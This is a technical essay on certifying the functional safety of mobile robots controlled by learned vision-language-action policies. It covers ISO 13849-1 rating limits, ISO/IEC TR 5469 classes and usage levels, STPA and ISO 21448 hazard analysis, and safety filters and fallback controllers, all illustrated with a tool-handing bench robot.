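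One could still try to calculate a dangerous failure rate. Suppose six people an hour enter the zone and the network misses one in 10,000. Counting each miss as a dangerous failure gives a rate of 6×10⁻⁴ per hour (about one every 1,700 hours), which is 600 times the upper limit of PL d. To get below that limit, the network would have to miss fewer than one person in six million. Demonstrating a rate that low would also require a problematic number of operating hours.

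A more serious problem is that the failure rate depends on the workplace as much as on the network. If there are six entries per hour, one in a hundred is by a person kneeling, and the network misses half of those, it will miss 0.03 kneeling people per hour. At a site where nobody kneels, the same network would have none of these failures. A relay's failure rate also depends on how it is used, but its maker can state the rate for a given load and number of operations. Nobody can list all the conditions that matter to a camera image in the same way.

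Other parts of the calculation also have no counterpart in a neural network. Frozen weights do not wear out, so the network has no MTTFD. Diagnostic coverage presupposes a list of dangerous failures and a test that detects them. A checksum can confirm that the weights are the ones the developers released, but not that the network's output for the current image is correct. The network's confidence is also a poor test, because classifiers often fail silently, with what TR 5469 calls "incorrect but confident outputs".

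Redundancy is the part of the method that fits neural networks worst. Two copies of the same network that receive the same image make the same mistake, so the share of failures common to both rises from 2% to 100%. Training two different networks should help, and TR 5469 suggests using different teams, training data, labelling rules and sensors. But it also cites research showing that adversarial examples, images with tiny deliberate changes that mislead a network, generally carry over to networks with other designs. Differently designed networks can therefore share weaknesses, and no checklist gives in advance the fraction of failures they will have in common.

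Even comparing channels is difficult with VLAs. A safety controller with two channels can stop the machine when their outputs disagree, because two fault-free channels produce the same output. Two fault-free copies of a policy like π0.7 can start from different random numbers and produce different paths around a crate. The controller would then stop a robot that has no fault. Averaging the two paths instead could send the robot into the crate.

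### Ordinary software has systematic errors too

All software errors are systematic, yet safety controllers that run software are rated PL e. If ISO 13849-1 and IEC 61508 can account for software bugs, why can't they account for a neural network's mistakes?

The PFHD covers only random hardware failures. For other failures, including software bugs, the standards require a development process that makes them unlikely. Engineers write a specification, trace each requirement to the code that implements it, review the code and test it against the specification, with stricter demands at higher levels.

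A trained network lacks most of what this process works on. According to TR 5469, the choice of training data replaces the written specification, so there are no individual statements to trace. The weights contain the behaviour, but a reviewer cannot check them line by line like a program, because no single weight has a meaning to check. In ordinary safety software, engineers try to keep the measures against different hazards separate, but training data added to a network for one hazard can change how it deals with another. If the company retrains its VLA to offer knives handle first, it also has to recheck how the robot drives past people.

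TR 5469 reviews each software measure in IEC 61508-3 and assesses which still work. Many do, including black-box testing, performance testing and configuration control. Coding standards suit the libraries that execute a network, but are "very difficult" to apply to the model itself. Formal verification (mathematical proof) is possible to some extent, but hardly for a whole AI system. One entry uses the safety requirement "detect all pedestrians" to illustrate how hard it is to define every case, such as a person in a wheelchair. The same entry describes a partial solution from existing standards for protective sensors, which break person detection down into measurable functions, such as how many pixels or measurement samples must return a value within a stated tolerance. Engineers can apply requirements like these whether or not the software is learned.

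This is far more useful for a person detector than for a VLA. A detector has one output, "person" or "no person", and an engineer can label a test image with the right answer. For the instruction "bring me the utility knife", thousands of arm movements are right and many others are dangerous, so the specification would have to describe what separates the right movements from the dangerous ones.

### The classes and usage levels of TR 5469

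TR 5469 sorts AI by whether engineers know how to assure the technology and by what the safety system uses it for. The first criterion gives three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology entirely under existing safety standards. Such technology could be a simple formula with a few learned values that an expert can check. For Class II, existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. For Class III, nobody knows which requirements and methods would do so.

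A single product can contain components of different classes. The software libraries that run a network may be Class I, but according to the report, deep learning models themselves are likely to be Class II or III.

The second criterion has six levels. The examples in this table apply them to the bench.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions in the safety function | The company relies on the VLA to hand over knives handle first |
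| A2 | Works in the safety system but cannot make its decisions | A network checks the scanner's window for dirt |
| B1 | Helps only in development, and the resulting function can make automated decisions | A learned tool writes logic for the safety controller |
| B2 | Helps only in development, and automated decisions are not possible | A language model suggests test cases |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The VLA's driving determines how often the scanner stops the robot |
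| D | Is outside the safety function and, through segregation and control, cannot affect it | A network on a separate computer forecasts which tools to reorder |

At level D, existing standards are enough for every class. At the other levels, Class I needs only the existing standards, Class II needs additional requirements, and Class III has no known route to certification. Levels A1 to C allow only technology that has finished learning before use, so a policy that keeps training at the customer's site would have to be at level D.

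The VLA in the first version of the robot fits level C rather than level D, even though a scanner and a controller handle the protective stop without it. TR 5469 gives an AI technique that changes the demand rate on a safety system as an example of level C, and the VLA does this. If it drives towards people ten times as often as the designers expected, the relay from the earlier example switches 60 times an hour instead of six. The relay's MTTFD drops from 167 years to 17, and the operator has to replace it after less than two years instead of about 17. The policy can therefore weaken the protective stop without any connection to the safety controller. An integrator can deal with this fairly easily by limiting and logging the number of stops, but must first notice that the design assumes a certain demand rate.

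Level D avoids most of the extra work, so assessors should expect developers to claim it too readily. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a model that predicts where leaking hydrogen will spread and shows the result to operators. A separate, conventional system performs the emergency shutdown, so the developers claim level D. The separation is sound engineering, but operators may act earlier or later because of the prediction and so change how often the shutdown system has to respond, which seems closer to level C.

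### What TS 22440 will add

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains information but no requirements. A manufacturer cannot comply with it, and a certificate claiming compliance would mean little. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification and will contain requirements. According to BSI, the British standards body, the committees on AI and functional safety are writing it together.

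TS 22440 has three parts: requirements, guidance and examples of application. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes the first part as covering AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from a machine controlled by AI, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. The knife handover falls under the first of these cases and the bench robot's scanner under the second. Engineers are to use the document alongside existing functional safety standards, so it will not replace ISO 13849-1 or IEC 61508.

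None of this is available for certification yet. According to the ISO/IEC project record for *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, the third part was a committee draft, and its comment period ended on 11 April 2026. A committee draft is an early version on which national bodies comment. The hydrogen paper, from October 2026, still describes TS 22440 as a committee draft. Assessors can use the drafts to see what the experts currently favor, but the requirements may change before publication.

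The car industry is further along. ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for AI to the two main safety standards for road vehicles, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), engineers assign specific safety requirements to the AI system and revise them as they learn what it can achieve. A newer project, led jointly by experts from China and the United States, aims to add numerical limits. In *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg*, 王 (2026) quotes Li Bo, a researcher at a Chinese institute for car standards, on a limit of one incident per 10,000 hours of autonomous driving, which engineers would divide among the AI subsystems.

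One incident in 10,000 hours is 10⁻⁴ per hour, 100 times the upper limit of PL d. The two figures are not directly comparable, because an incident need not be a dangerous failure. Dividing a failure budget also requires subsystems whose individual failures engineers can recognise. They might divide it between a pedestrian detector and a path planner, but not between a VLA's vision encoder and its language backbone, because nobody can say what either should output.

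### Should a network carry a safety function at all?

Some safety specialists would keep AI out of safety functions, regardless of class or level. In EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026), Michael Bearman accepts that AI can improve warehouse work but would not make it responsible for safety. Much in the standards supports him. TR 5469 notes that some safety standards explicitly forbid AI. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3 recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, although its committee is reviewing that entry. Excluding AI is also easy to enforce, since an assessor only has to confirm that the safety function contains no learned component and can then use ISO 13849-1 as it stands.

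Sharif takes a position between the two. He wants to combine AI perception with a deterministic safety kernel that behaves predictably even when perception fails. His company has an interest in this arrangement, but the idea is common among engineers. How well it works depends on where the kernel gets its information. A kernel with its own scanner can stop the robot when the network misses a person. If the kernel relies on the network's list of people, it will calculate the correct distance to everyone on the list but ignore anyone the network missed.

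He also proposes replacing expensive safety-rated sensors with an array of diverse, cheaper ones and validating the system as a whole. ISO 13849-1 allows designers to build a good safety function from modest components, as long as the channels are separate. If a single network combines the data from all the sensors, the function has only one channel from that point on, regardless of the number of sensors.

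TR 5469 is written for developers who want to use AI inside a safety function. Its approach is to surround a Class II model with other measures, including a conventional backup that takes over when a monitor detects trouble, fixed limits on what the model can command, and several diverse models that vote. It treats human supervision as less reliable, giving the example of a driver who takes over from an automated car because it seems to be driving too carefully, without realising that there is black ice on the road.

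TR 5469 allows statistical evidence for the model's remaining errors. Engineers choose the number of test images based on the target failure rate, test a person detector on this large set, and calculate a confidence interval for its error rate. TR 5469 acknowledges that this gives no hard upper limit on the error rate and that the result holds only if the test images sufficiently resemble those the camera will capture in use. The kneeling person is therefore a problem again unless the test set includes enough images of kneeling people.

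The best argument for allowing AI in safety functions is that some hazards have no conventional sensor. A scanner measures distance and cannot tell a blade from a handle, so a ban on AI would leave no way to make that distinction and would give the person at the bench less protection. This is a good reason to add a learned detector to measures that are already sufficient, which TR 5469 allows at level C, but a weaker reason to rely on the detector, because the company has other choices, such as the knives with locked blades. European law leaves the dispute open. It allows for learned safety functions, with two categories for them in the Machinery Regulation, but provides no method for rating one.

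The two sides agree more on particular cases than on the principle. A network that only detects people, in a defined area with controlled lighting and a conventional stop as a backup, is a plausible Class II component, and a notified body could examine the evidence for it. A VLA that must hand over any knife safely after any instruction would be at level A1. Nobody has yet identified a set of properties and methods that would reduce its risk enough, so for now it belongs in Class III.

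## Analysing hazards when the controller is a learned policy

An assessor must work out which safety functions a robot needs before anyone can rate them. The bench robot has a protective stop because an assessor thought of a crushed hand. The knife would have no safeguard if nobody had thought of the blade. For machinery, ISO 12100 sets out the method. The designer defines the machine's limits, which include its intended use, foreseeable misuse, working space and lifetime. The designer then identifies the hazards within those limits in each phase of the machine's life, including cleaning and repair, and estimates each risk from the severity and likelihood of harm. If a risk is too high, the designer reduces it and repeats the assessment, because a new guard can create a new hazard. The standard covers harm to people but not damage to property. The 2010 edition still applies, and BSI's *BS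 EN ISO 12100 Safety of machinery* (2026) is the third draft of its revision, dated 20 July.

ISO 12100 gives little help with finding the hazards of a particular robot. *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021) calls the standard's procedures quite generic and lists more specific methods that engineers have adapted for robots. To compare such methods, suppose the company has set these limits for the bench robot: it works indoors for trained workers, carries tools from a fixed list between the store and the bench, and hands the tools over directly.

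### Parts, deviations and commands

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst goes through a list of parts and asks how each can fail, what the robot would then do and how anyone would notice. On the bench robot, this identifies a gripper that opens when the power drops and lets a knife fall. The protective stop's diagnostic coverage also depends on this kind of analysis. For the VLA, the analyst can write little more than "outputs a wrong movement", with any injury as the effect. FMEA also has no entry for the robot driving towards someone kneeling behind a crate, because no part has failed. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) points out that FMEA relies on a division into modules that an end-to-end policy does not have.

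In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), analysts combine each intended step with guide words such as "no", "more", "early", "reverse" and "other than". In a chemical plant, "flow" with "reverse" gives a backflow. At the bench, "the robot offers the knife handle first" with "reverse" gives a robot that offers the blade first. "The arm moves only if its path is clear" with "other than" gives an arm that moves as if its path were clear while a hand is in it. The analysts find both dangers at the bench without assuming that anything is broken.

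The method also doesn't take much work. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, applied it to diagrams of three robots, including a wheeled factory robot with an arm that can hand objects to people. For that robot, an analyst examined 1,694 possible deviations and identified 21 hazards in less than half a month of work. But HAZOP can vary only the steps that somebody has described, and it reveals little about causes. In one of Guiochet's examples, a robot starts helping a patient to stand up when its battery charge is too low, and the possible causes listed are a hardware or software failure and a specification error. An entry like this would give the certifier almost no information about why a VLA might make a wrong movement.

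System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the commands a controller gives. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) treats safety as a matter of control, so an accident can happen because a working controller gives the wrong command. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a landing spacecraft whose legs vibrate as they unfold. The vibration produces a touchdown signal, and the computer switches off the thruster while the craft is still in the air. FMEA of the sensor, the computer and the thruster could miss this hazard, because the fault lies in how the parts interact and none of them has to break.

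Leveson, who created STPA, says that controlled studies show it finds more causes than the older methods, and that those methods assume component failures. The second claim is fair to FMEA but much less so to HAZOP, which examines deviations from design intent. Other comparisons do not settle which method finds the most causes. *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Zio, 2022) applies all four to an automatic emergency brake, but evaluates them with a technology acceptance model, which concerns whether people will adopt a method. The paper also discusses combining the methods. A combination suits the bench robot, where FMEA can cover the scanner, relays and brakes, and STPA can cover the VLA and the people around the robot.

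### STPA of the workbench robot

STPA begins with the losses to prevent. In this example, they are injury to a person (L1), damage to tools or equipment (L2) and a tool that never arrives (L3). Only L1 matters for ISO 12100, so the rest of the example covers L1.

The analyst then names the hazards that lead to these losses. In the method of Leveson and Thomas, a hazard is a state of the whole system that would lead to a loss in some worst case, and it must not be a state that the system needs to be in to do its job. This rules out "the robot is close to a person", since a robot cannot hand over a tool from across the room. Three hazards remain:

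- H1: Part of the robot, or its load, moves against someone's body fast or hard enough to injure.
- H2: An exposed blade points at a person within reach.
- H3: A tool falls where it can hit or cut someone.

The next step is the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom, and what information comes back. The bench has four controllers:

- The company trains the VLA and sets the list of permitted tasks. It receives logs and incident reports.
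- The person at the bench gives instructions and takes the tools. This person can see and hear the robot.
- The VLA commands the wheels, arm and gripper. It receives joint positions and camera images that can be three quarters of a second old.
- The safety controller can only stop the robot. It receives the scanner's on-off signal.

STPA normally describes each controller as having a process model, which represents the current situation, and a control algorithm, which uses that model to select a command. An engineer can look up both in a hand-written controller, where, for example, a variable may record whether a person is present. A VLA has no such variable, but the analyst can still say which commands would be unsafe in which situations, and the next step requires only that.

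An analyst needs commands that can be discussed, but a VLA may output 50 sets of numbers a second. Senczyszyn and colleagues warn that examining every combination of situation and action quickly becomes intractable, so they divide the robot's mission into phases and analyse recognisable behaviours in each. The bench robot's phases could be fetching, driving, handing over and returning. The table applies the four kinds of unsafe control action to two behaviours in the handover phase.

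| Kind of unsafe action | Moving the arm | Handing over a knife |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The arm does not back away after trapping a hand against the bench (H1) | The gripper does not open when the person pulls, so the knife comes free with a jerk (H2) |
| Given when unsafe | The arm moves while a hand is in its path (H1) | The robot offers the knife blade first (H2) |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The arm withdraws before the person has let go of the tool (H1) | The gripper opens before the person has hold of the handle (H3) |
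| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The arm keeps moving after a hand has entered its path (H1) | The wrist stops turning halfway, with the blade towards the person (H2) |

Each entry needs five elements, which *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) lists as source, type, control action, context and link to a hazard. For example, the VLA (source) provides (type) an arm movement (control action) while a hand is in the path (context), which leads to H1 (link to a hazard). The context matters most, because the same movement is harmless when the path is clear.

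If the safety controller triggers a protective stop while the arm is pressing a hand against the bench, the hand stays trapped. "Stop" is therefore an unsafe control action in that context, and the robot must let people push the arm off. Checking that the scanner and controller work correctly would not reveal this requirement.

### One unsafe action, many possible causes

In the last step, the analyst writes scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could occur. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a formal structure for these scenarios, partly so that reviewers can find gaps. For a VLA, the analyst can consider each part of the network in order, and then the person giving instructions.

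| Possible cause in | The arm moves while a hand is in its path | The robot hands over the knife blade first |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | A dark glove on a dark bench barely changes the image features | The blade covers too few pixels to show which way it points |
| Connector | The difference between a glove and a rag is lost before the backbone | The type of object gets through, but its direction does not |
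| Language backbone | Features of the hand arrive, but the word "quickly" has more influence on the output | Training has not linked "bring me" with the direction of a blade |
| Action head | The robot is executing a chunk of actions computed before the hand appeared | Most demonstrations used spanners, and the head reproduces their wrist angle |
| Human instructor | Someone says "carry on" while a colleague reaches in | Someone asks to see the blade first |

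These are hypotheses, but some are easy to check for plausibility. OpenVLA's input image is 224 pixels wide. If it covers a metre of bench, each pixel covers about 4.5 millimetres, and two centimetres of exposed blade span fewer than five pixels. A certifier therefore has good reason to ask for a camera on the robot's wrist.

All the causes in one column lead to the same visible behaviour, so the certifier can set a requirement for that behaviour without knowing which cause produced it. The requirement "No exposed blade may point at a person within reach" applies whether the cause is a poor image or a badly worded instruction. The repair, however, depends on the cause, since a better lens will not help if the demonstrations were wrong. Finding the cause takes experiments on the network's internals.

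Some causes arise before the robot reaches the bench. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning, and 29 of them modelled only the system in operation. The paper's own version, DeepSTPA, also treats developers as controllers who can take unsafe actions. Its example is an emergency brake trained by trial and error, where one unsafe action is writing an incomplete reward function, the formula that scores the system's behaviour during training. At the bench, an equivalent action would be providing no demonstrations with gloved hands. An assessor can check for that in the company's training records.

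DeepSTPA also extends the control structure to single layers of the network. For the brake, Qi and colleagues suggest that one layer may scan the image in steps that are too large. Analysing single layers works less well for parts such as OpenVLA's connector, which have no requirement to violate. Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as more comprehensive than ordinary STPA but slower and harder. They base this rating on their own judgement, not on a count of the real hazards each method found.

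The person instructing the robot deserves as much attention as the network. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) analysed MammoBot, a two-armed prototype that holds patients in position for a breast X-ray while staff have to keep away from the radiation. They used a method related to HAZOP for the robot's workflow and STPA for the radiographer and patient. Many hazards came from bad timing, premature actions and people misreading the robot's state, even when every component was working.

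Their requirements changed as a result. Originally, MammoBot had to respond to the radiographer's commands within one second. Now it may carry out a command only once start-up is complete, the patient's posture is valid and the patient is ready, and the one-second limit applies after those checks. A new requirement adds a waiting period after each change of posture. Similarly, the bench robot's gripper could be required to open only after a steady half-second pull on the tool. MammoBot has separate steps for detecting posture, planning and moving, so its designers can put a check between them. With a VLA that goes straight from image to movement, the check has to be outside the policy.

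### When performance is insufficient

Standards that deal with faults do not cover the case of the kneeling person behind the crate. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard on faults in electronic systems, assumes that the intended function is safe and covers deviations from it. ISO 21448 covers the remaining cases, in which a function is dangerous even though its electronics and software have no such faults. It explicitly includes machine learning algorithms.

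ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) is based on two terms. A functional insufficiency is a gap in the specification or a limit of technical capability, and a triggering condition is a specific circumstance that activates it. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on a motorway. The insufficiency is the inaccurate recognition, and the triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle. At the bench, the triggering condition is a person kneeling behind a crate. Because the standard covers both kinds of insufficiency, the analysis can go ahead even if assessors disagree about which kind the bench case involves.

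The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. For known hazardous scenarios, developers improve the function or restrict its use until the remaining risk is acceptable. Unknown hazardous scenarios are harder because developers must first find them through varied tests, long trials and monitoring in use. They can then treat each one they find as a known scenario. They can never show that none are left, so under the standard, they evaluate the remaining risk.

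STPA can help identify triggering conditions. An annex of ISO 21448 lists it as a method for doing so, and *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) tries it on an autonomous vehicle. For the bench robot, the dark glove and the word "quickly" are candidates, which ISO calls "potential" triggering conditions until somebody shows that they can start the dangerous behaviour. Robot benchmarks are another source of candidates. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStage*, built 97 risk scenarios for policies that follow language instructions, grouped by whether the danger arises before, during or after the task. They score safety separately from task success, which matters here because a robot can complete its task unsafely, for example by delivering a knife blade first.

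ISO 21448 applies only to road vehicles, and ISO has marked it for revision. Following it does not give a robot maker a presumption of conformity under the Machinery Regulation. But its vocabulary, its search for triggering conditions and its distinction between direct and indirect misuse carry over easily to robots. Direct misuse can set off the dangerous behaviour, as when somebody tells the robot to fetch an object that is not on the list. Indirect misuse makes the outcome worse, as when somebody turns their back on a moving arm they are supposed to watch.

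Other parts of the standard fit less well. One of ISO's examples derives an acceptable accident rate per kilometre from traffic statistics, and there are no comparable statistics for robots handing tools to people. The standard also provides separate analyses for sensing and planning. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applies the planning methods to a car's trajectory planner, but a VLA has no separate planner to analyse. The certifier has to treat the policy as one element, and any insufficiency in it can lead directly to dangerous behaviour unless something outside the policy prevents it. Finally, the search for unknown scenarios is bounded in driving because driving is one task, however varied. For a VLA, only the list of permitted tasks bounds that search.

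### Which requirements a safety sensor can check

The hazard analysis produces a list of requirements, and the certifier needs to know which of them a conventional safety device could check. These devices measure distance, speed, force or presence in a zone, so they cannot detect hazards that depend on what an object is, such as a blade.

| Requirement for the bench robot | What a device must measure or recognise | Is a safety sensor enough? |
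|---|---|---|
| The wheels stop before the robot reaches a person | Distance | Yes |
| The arm moves slowly near the bench | Speed and zone | Yes |
| The arm presses on nobody harder than a set limit | Force | Yes |
| The gripper opens only when a person has hold of the tool | Force, and who or what is pulling | Partly |
| The arm may approach tools but not hands | The difference between a hand and a tool | No |
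| No exposed blade points at a person within reach | The blade, its direction and the person | No |
| The robot refuses tasks that are not on the list | The meaning of the instruction | No |

Kim and colleagues call the physical group "action safety" and the semantic group "decision safety". They add a third group, "human-centred safety", which includes whether people find the robot predictable. The company would need trials with people to check a requirement that workers can tell where the robot will go next, because it concerns the workers as much as the robot.

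Some requirements belong to both groups. Kim and colleagues give not pouring coffee too fast as an example of decision safety. A sensor can measure the arm's speed, but the right limit depends on whether there is hot coffee in the cup. A speed monitor is enough if the robot always stays within the limit for hot coffee, but this makes the robot slow.

Other semantic requirements can be replaced in the same way. The robot could carry every knife in a closed holder, with a switch that confirms the holder is shut, so that it doesn't have to recognise blades. It could also avoid direct handovers by putting tools on a tray and staying away while a hand is in the tray's zone. A certifier should look for such substitutes early, since each one means assessing a switch or a scanner instead of the policy. Their assumptions still need checking. The holder protects people only from tools that the company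 has classed as knives, so a screwdriver with a broken, sharp tip would be carried without one. Where no substitute is good enough, the requirement remains semantic, and the company has to decide what will enforce it.

### STPA on a learned drone policy

In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn and colleagues analysed a policy without internal modules. A simulated delivery drone learned by trial and error to fly through a forest, using a laser distance sensor, satellite positioning and motion sensors. Its requirements included staying at least 25 centimetres from obstacles. They divided the flight into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing, and identified four unsafe actions for obstacle avoidance, such as avoiding a tree too late or not strongly enough.

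The developers could not read the causes off the network, so they looked for them by flying the drone past obstacles repeatedly under different conditions. With one tree, the success rate was 100% in still air, 95% in a wind of 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. With three trees and no wind, it was 90%. Using the recorded flight paths, the developers linked most of the failures to one of the four unsafe actions, avoiding an obstacle too weakly or too strongly. This was more useful than a success rate alone because it showed them what to change in training. They added practice in wind and a penalty for flying too close, but did not report the results.

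Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with wind up to 4.5 metres per second, but their own analysis does not support this. At that wind speed the drone failed in one flight out of twenty. Even in still air it came within 25 centimetres of the tree, which they had defined as a hazard at the start, yet they counted those flights as successes. An assessor should therefore check that the tests measure the hazards in the analysis and not just whether the robot finished its task.

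The drone also had an easier problem than the bench robot. Its hazards were distances, which a simulator can measure in every flight, and it took no instructions. To repeat the exercise for the knife, someone would have to label the blade's direction in every trial and vary the wording of the request as well as the lighting.

### Language models as analysts

STPA produces a lot of text because every command can be unsafe in up to four ways, each of those can have several causes, and each cause may lead to a requirement. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) warns that the number of entries can grow exponentially, and proposes using language models for the repetitive parts and software to maintain the links between losses, hazards and requirements. With or without language models, an assessor can use those links to find which requirement covers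 a given hazard.

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that language models were effective at working through a checklist of ways a command can go wrong, such as being absent, mistimed or stopped early. Practitioners then review the results and decide what to change. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to the analysis tool itself, because a tool that misses a hazard can contribute to an accident.

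SafeGate, the system in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), analyses hazards while the robot is in operation. Each time the robot receives a command, a language model fills in a matrix of 12 cells. The rows are the task, the environment and the user, and the columns are physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards. A consequential hazard is one where the action seems safe but its result is not, such as a knife left open on the bench. This analysis could catch combinations that no designer foresaw. But the model works from a written description of the scene, so if the description does not mention that the blade is out, the analysis may miss it. And because each matrix is created only after a command, an assessor cannot review it before the robot goes on sale. The assessor would have to evaluate SafeGate itself as a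 learned component that makes safety decisions.

A language model used at the design stage is easier to accept, because people can check its list of hazards before anyone relies on it. But they will notice a nonsensical hazard far more easily than a missing one. The model may also have learned from much the same text as the VLA's language backbone, so the robot could fail to avoid a danger that is rare in that text, and the analysis could omit it too. A sensible rule is to let the model add entries to the analysis but never delete them, and to have people who know the work at the bench write their own list before reading the model's.

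## Deciding which safety functions to keep outside the learned policy

Each requirement from the hazard analysis needs something to enforce it. At the bench, the company can put safety-rated stops and limits around the policy, add a safety filter that alters dangerous commands, add a monitor that switches control to a simpler controller, or train the policy to behave safely.

| Option | What happens to a dangerous command | What has to work |
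|---|---|---|
| Rated stops and limits | The robot stops, or cannot exceed the limit | Sensors, safety controller and drives |
| Safety filter | The filter substitutes the nearest permitted command | Measurements, a model of the robot's motion and a written constraint |
| Monitor with fallback | A simpler controller takes over | The monitor, the switch and the fallback |
| Safety training | The policy should not issue it | The policy |

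A robot can use all four. The assessor needs to know which ones the risk assessment counts as protection, because each of those is a safety function and needs the evidence required for one. The company can add the others more freely, for example to reduce how often the safety functions have to act.

### Rated stops and limits

The bench robot's protective stop works the same way whatever the VLA commands. The company can retrain the VLA without redoing the calculations for the stop, as long as the robot's mass, top speed and expected number of stops stay within the original assumptions.

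The drawback is the distance the robot must keep from people. The scanner needed 2.34 metres with the robot moving at 1 metre per second. If a rated speed limit held the wheels to 0.3 metres per second near the bench, the distance with the same response time would be (1.6 + 0.3) × 0.40 + 1.2 + 0.1 = 2.06 metres. Slowing the robot by 70% shortens the distance by only 28 centimetres, because most of it comes from the person's walking speed and reach. The robot would have to stop two metres away and let the person come to it. During the handover, rated limits on the arm's speed and force would replace the scanner.

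### Handing over to a simpler controller

Instead of stopping the robot, a monitor can switch to a verified controller, which can be more useful. In the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha, an unverified controller runs the machine while a decision module checks how close the machine is to the edge of a region known to be safe. The module switches to the verified controller when the machine nears that edge. Aerospace engineers use this pattern for flight control and spacecraft. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using it to limit the authority of learned controllers instead of making them fully verifiable.

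At the bench, the fallback could be a short hand-written program that draws the arm back and lowers the tool onto a tray. The switch has to happen while the fallback can still succeed. If the fallback only brakes the wheels, slowing the robot steadily from 1 metre per second to a stop in 0.30 seconds, the robot travels 15 centimetres while braking. If the monitor takes 0.1 seconds to trigger the fallback, the robot travels another 10 centimetres, so the monitor must start responding at least 25 centimetres before the point of danger.

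The research institute Fraunhofer IKS tested a related design for Hitachi. The institute's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a simulated arm that learned by trial and error to move a workpiece while a person entered its workspace in various ways. The engineers surrounded the learned planner with several protective and monitoring measures, following the architecture in TR 5469, and ran 10,000 scenarios. Each measure raised the share of scenarios that ended safely, and combining them raised it further. The measures also intervened in some scenarios that the planner would have completed safely without them. Fraunhofer IKS considers the resulting loss of productivity acceptable, but each factory operator would have to judge that for themselves.

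All these designs are attractive because the safety argument should still hold when the policy changes. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) give three conditions for this in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*. The policy must have no other route to the motors, and the fallback must have its own certificate. The third condition concerns retries. Suppose a gate tests each proposed action separately and wrongly admits 5% of dangerous ones. If the policy makes a new proposal after each rejection, and the gate's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten dangerous proposals gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. After 50 dangerous proposals, it is 92%.

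Wan and colleagues solve this by having the gate define the whole set of permitted actions without relying on anything the policy supplies. Designers then need to limit the probability that this set contains any dangerous action, which the policy cannot raise by making more proposals. An assessor should therefore ask whether a quoted error rate applies to one proposal or to everything the policy might propose.

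### Deriving a control barrier filter

A control barrier filter defines such a set with an inequality. The engineer first chooses a margin h that is positive while the robot is safe. If d is the distance to a person and the robot must stay at least half a metre away, then h = d − 0.5 metres. The filter permits only commands that satisfy this rule:

dh/dt + h ≥ 0

The second term has a rate constant of 1 per second, which makes the units match. The rule allows the margin to shrink, but more slowly as it gets smaller. If the robot always approaches as fast as the rule permits, dh/dt = −h, so the margin after t seconds is its starting value times e⁻ᵗ. This approaches zero without reaching it, so a robot that starts outside the half-metre zone stays outside.

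Suppose the robot is 1.2 metres from someone standing still, so h is 0.7 metres. If it approaches at speed v, h changes at a rate of −v. The rule becomes −v + 0.7 ≥ 0, which allows at most 0.7 metres per second. If the VLA commands 1.0, the filter cuts the command to 0.7. After a second of driving at the maximum permitted speed, which falls as it gets closer, the robot is 0.76 metres from the person and may approach at only 0.26 metres per second.

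If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the margin changes at −v − 1.6. So v can be at most 0.7 − 1.6 = −0.9, which means the robot must retreat at 0.9 metres per second or more. If the person keeps walking, the required speed rises as the margin shrinks, and at a distance of 1.1 metres it equals the robot's top speed of 1 metre per second. From then on, no available command satisfies the rule. Even with the robot in full retreat, the gap closes at 0.6 metres per second, and the person enters the half-metre zone one second later.

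A real filter has many such inequalities, for different parts of the robot and different obstacles. It computes the command that satisfies all of them and is closest to the policy's own. Finding that command is a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem that a computer can solve in milliseconds. The robot can still drive past a person at full speed if its path does not reduce the distance too quickly. But two inequalities can conflict, for example when one person walks towards the robot and another stands behind it.

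### What the guarantee assumes

The proof assumes that the filter uses the current distance. If the bench robot's filter used images 0.75 seconds old, a robot starting from rest 1.2 metres from a person would drive at 0.7 metres per second for the first 0.75 seconds, because the images would still show the original distance. The gap would shrink to about 32 centimetres before the filter reversed the robot. This would break the half-metre limit even though the formula is correct and the person has not moved.

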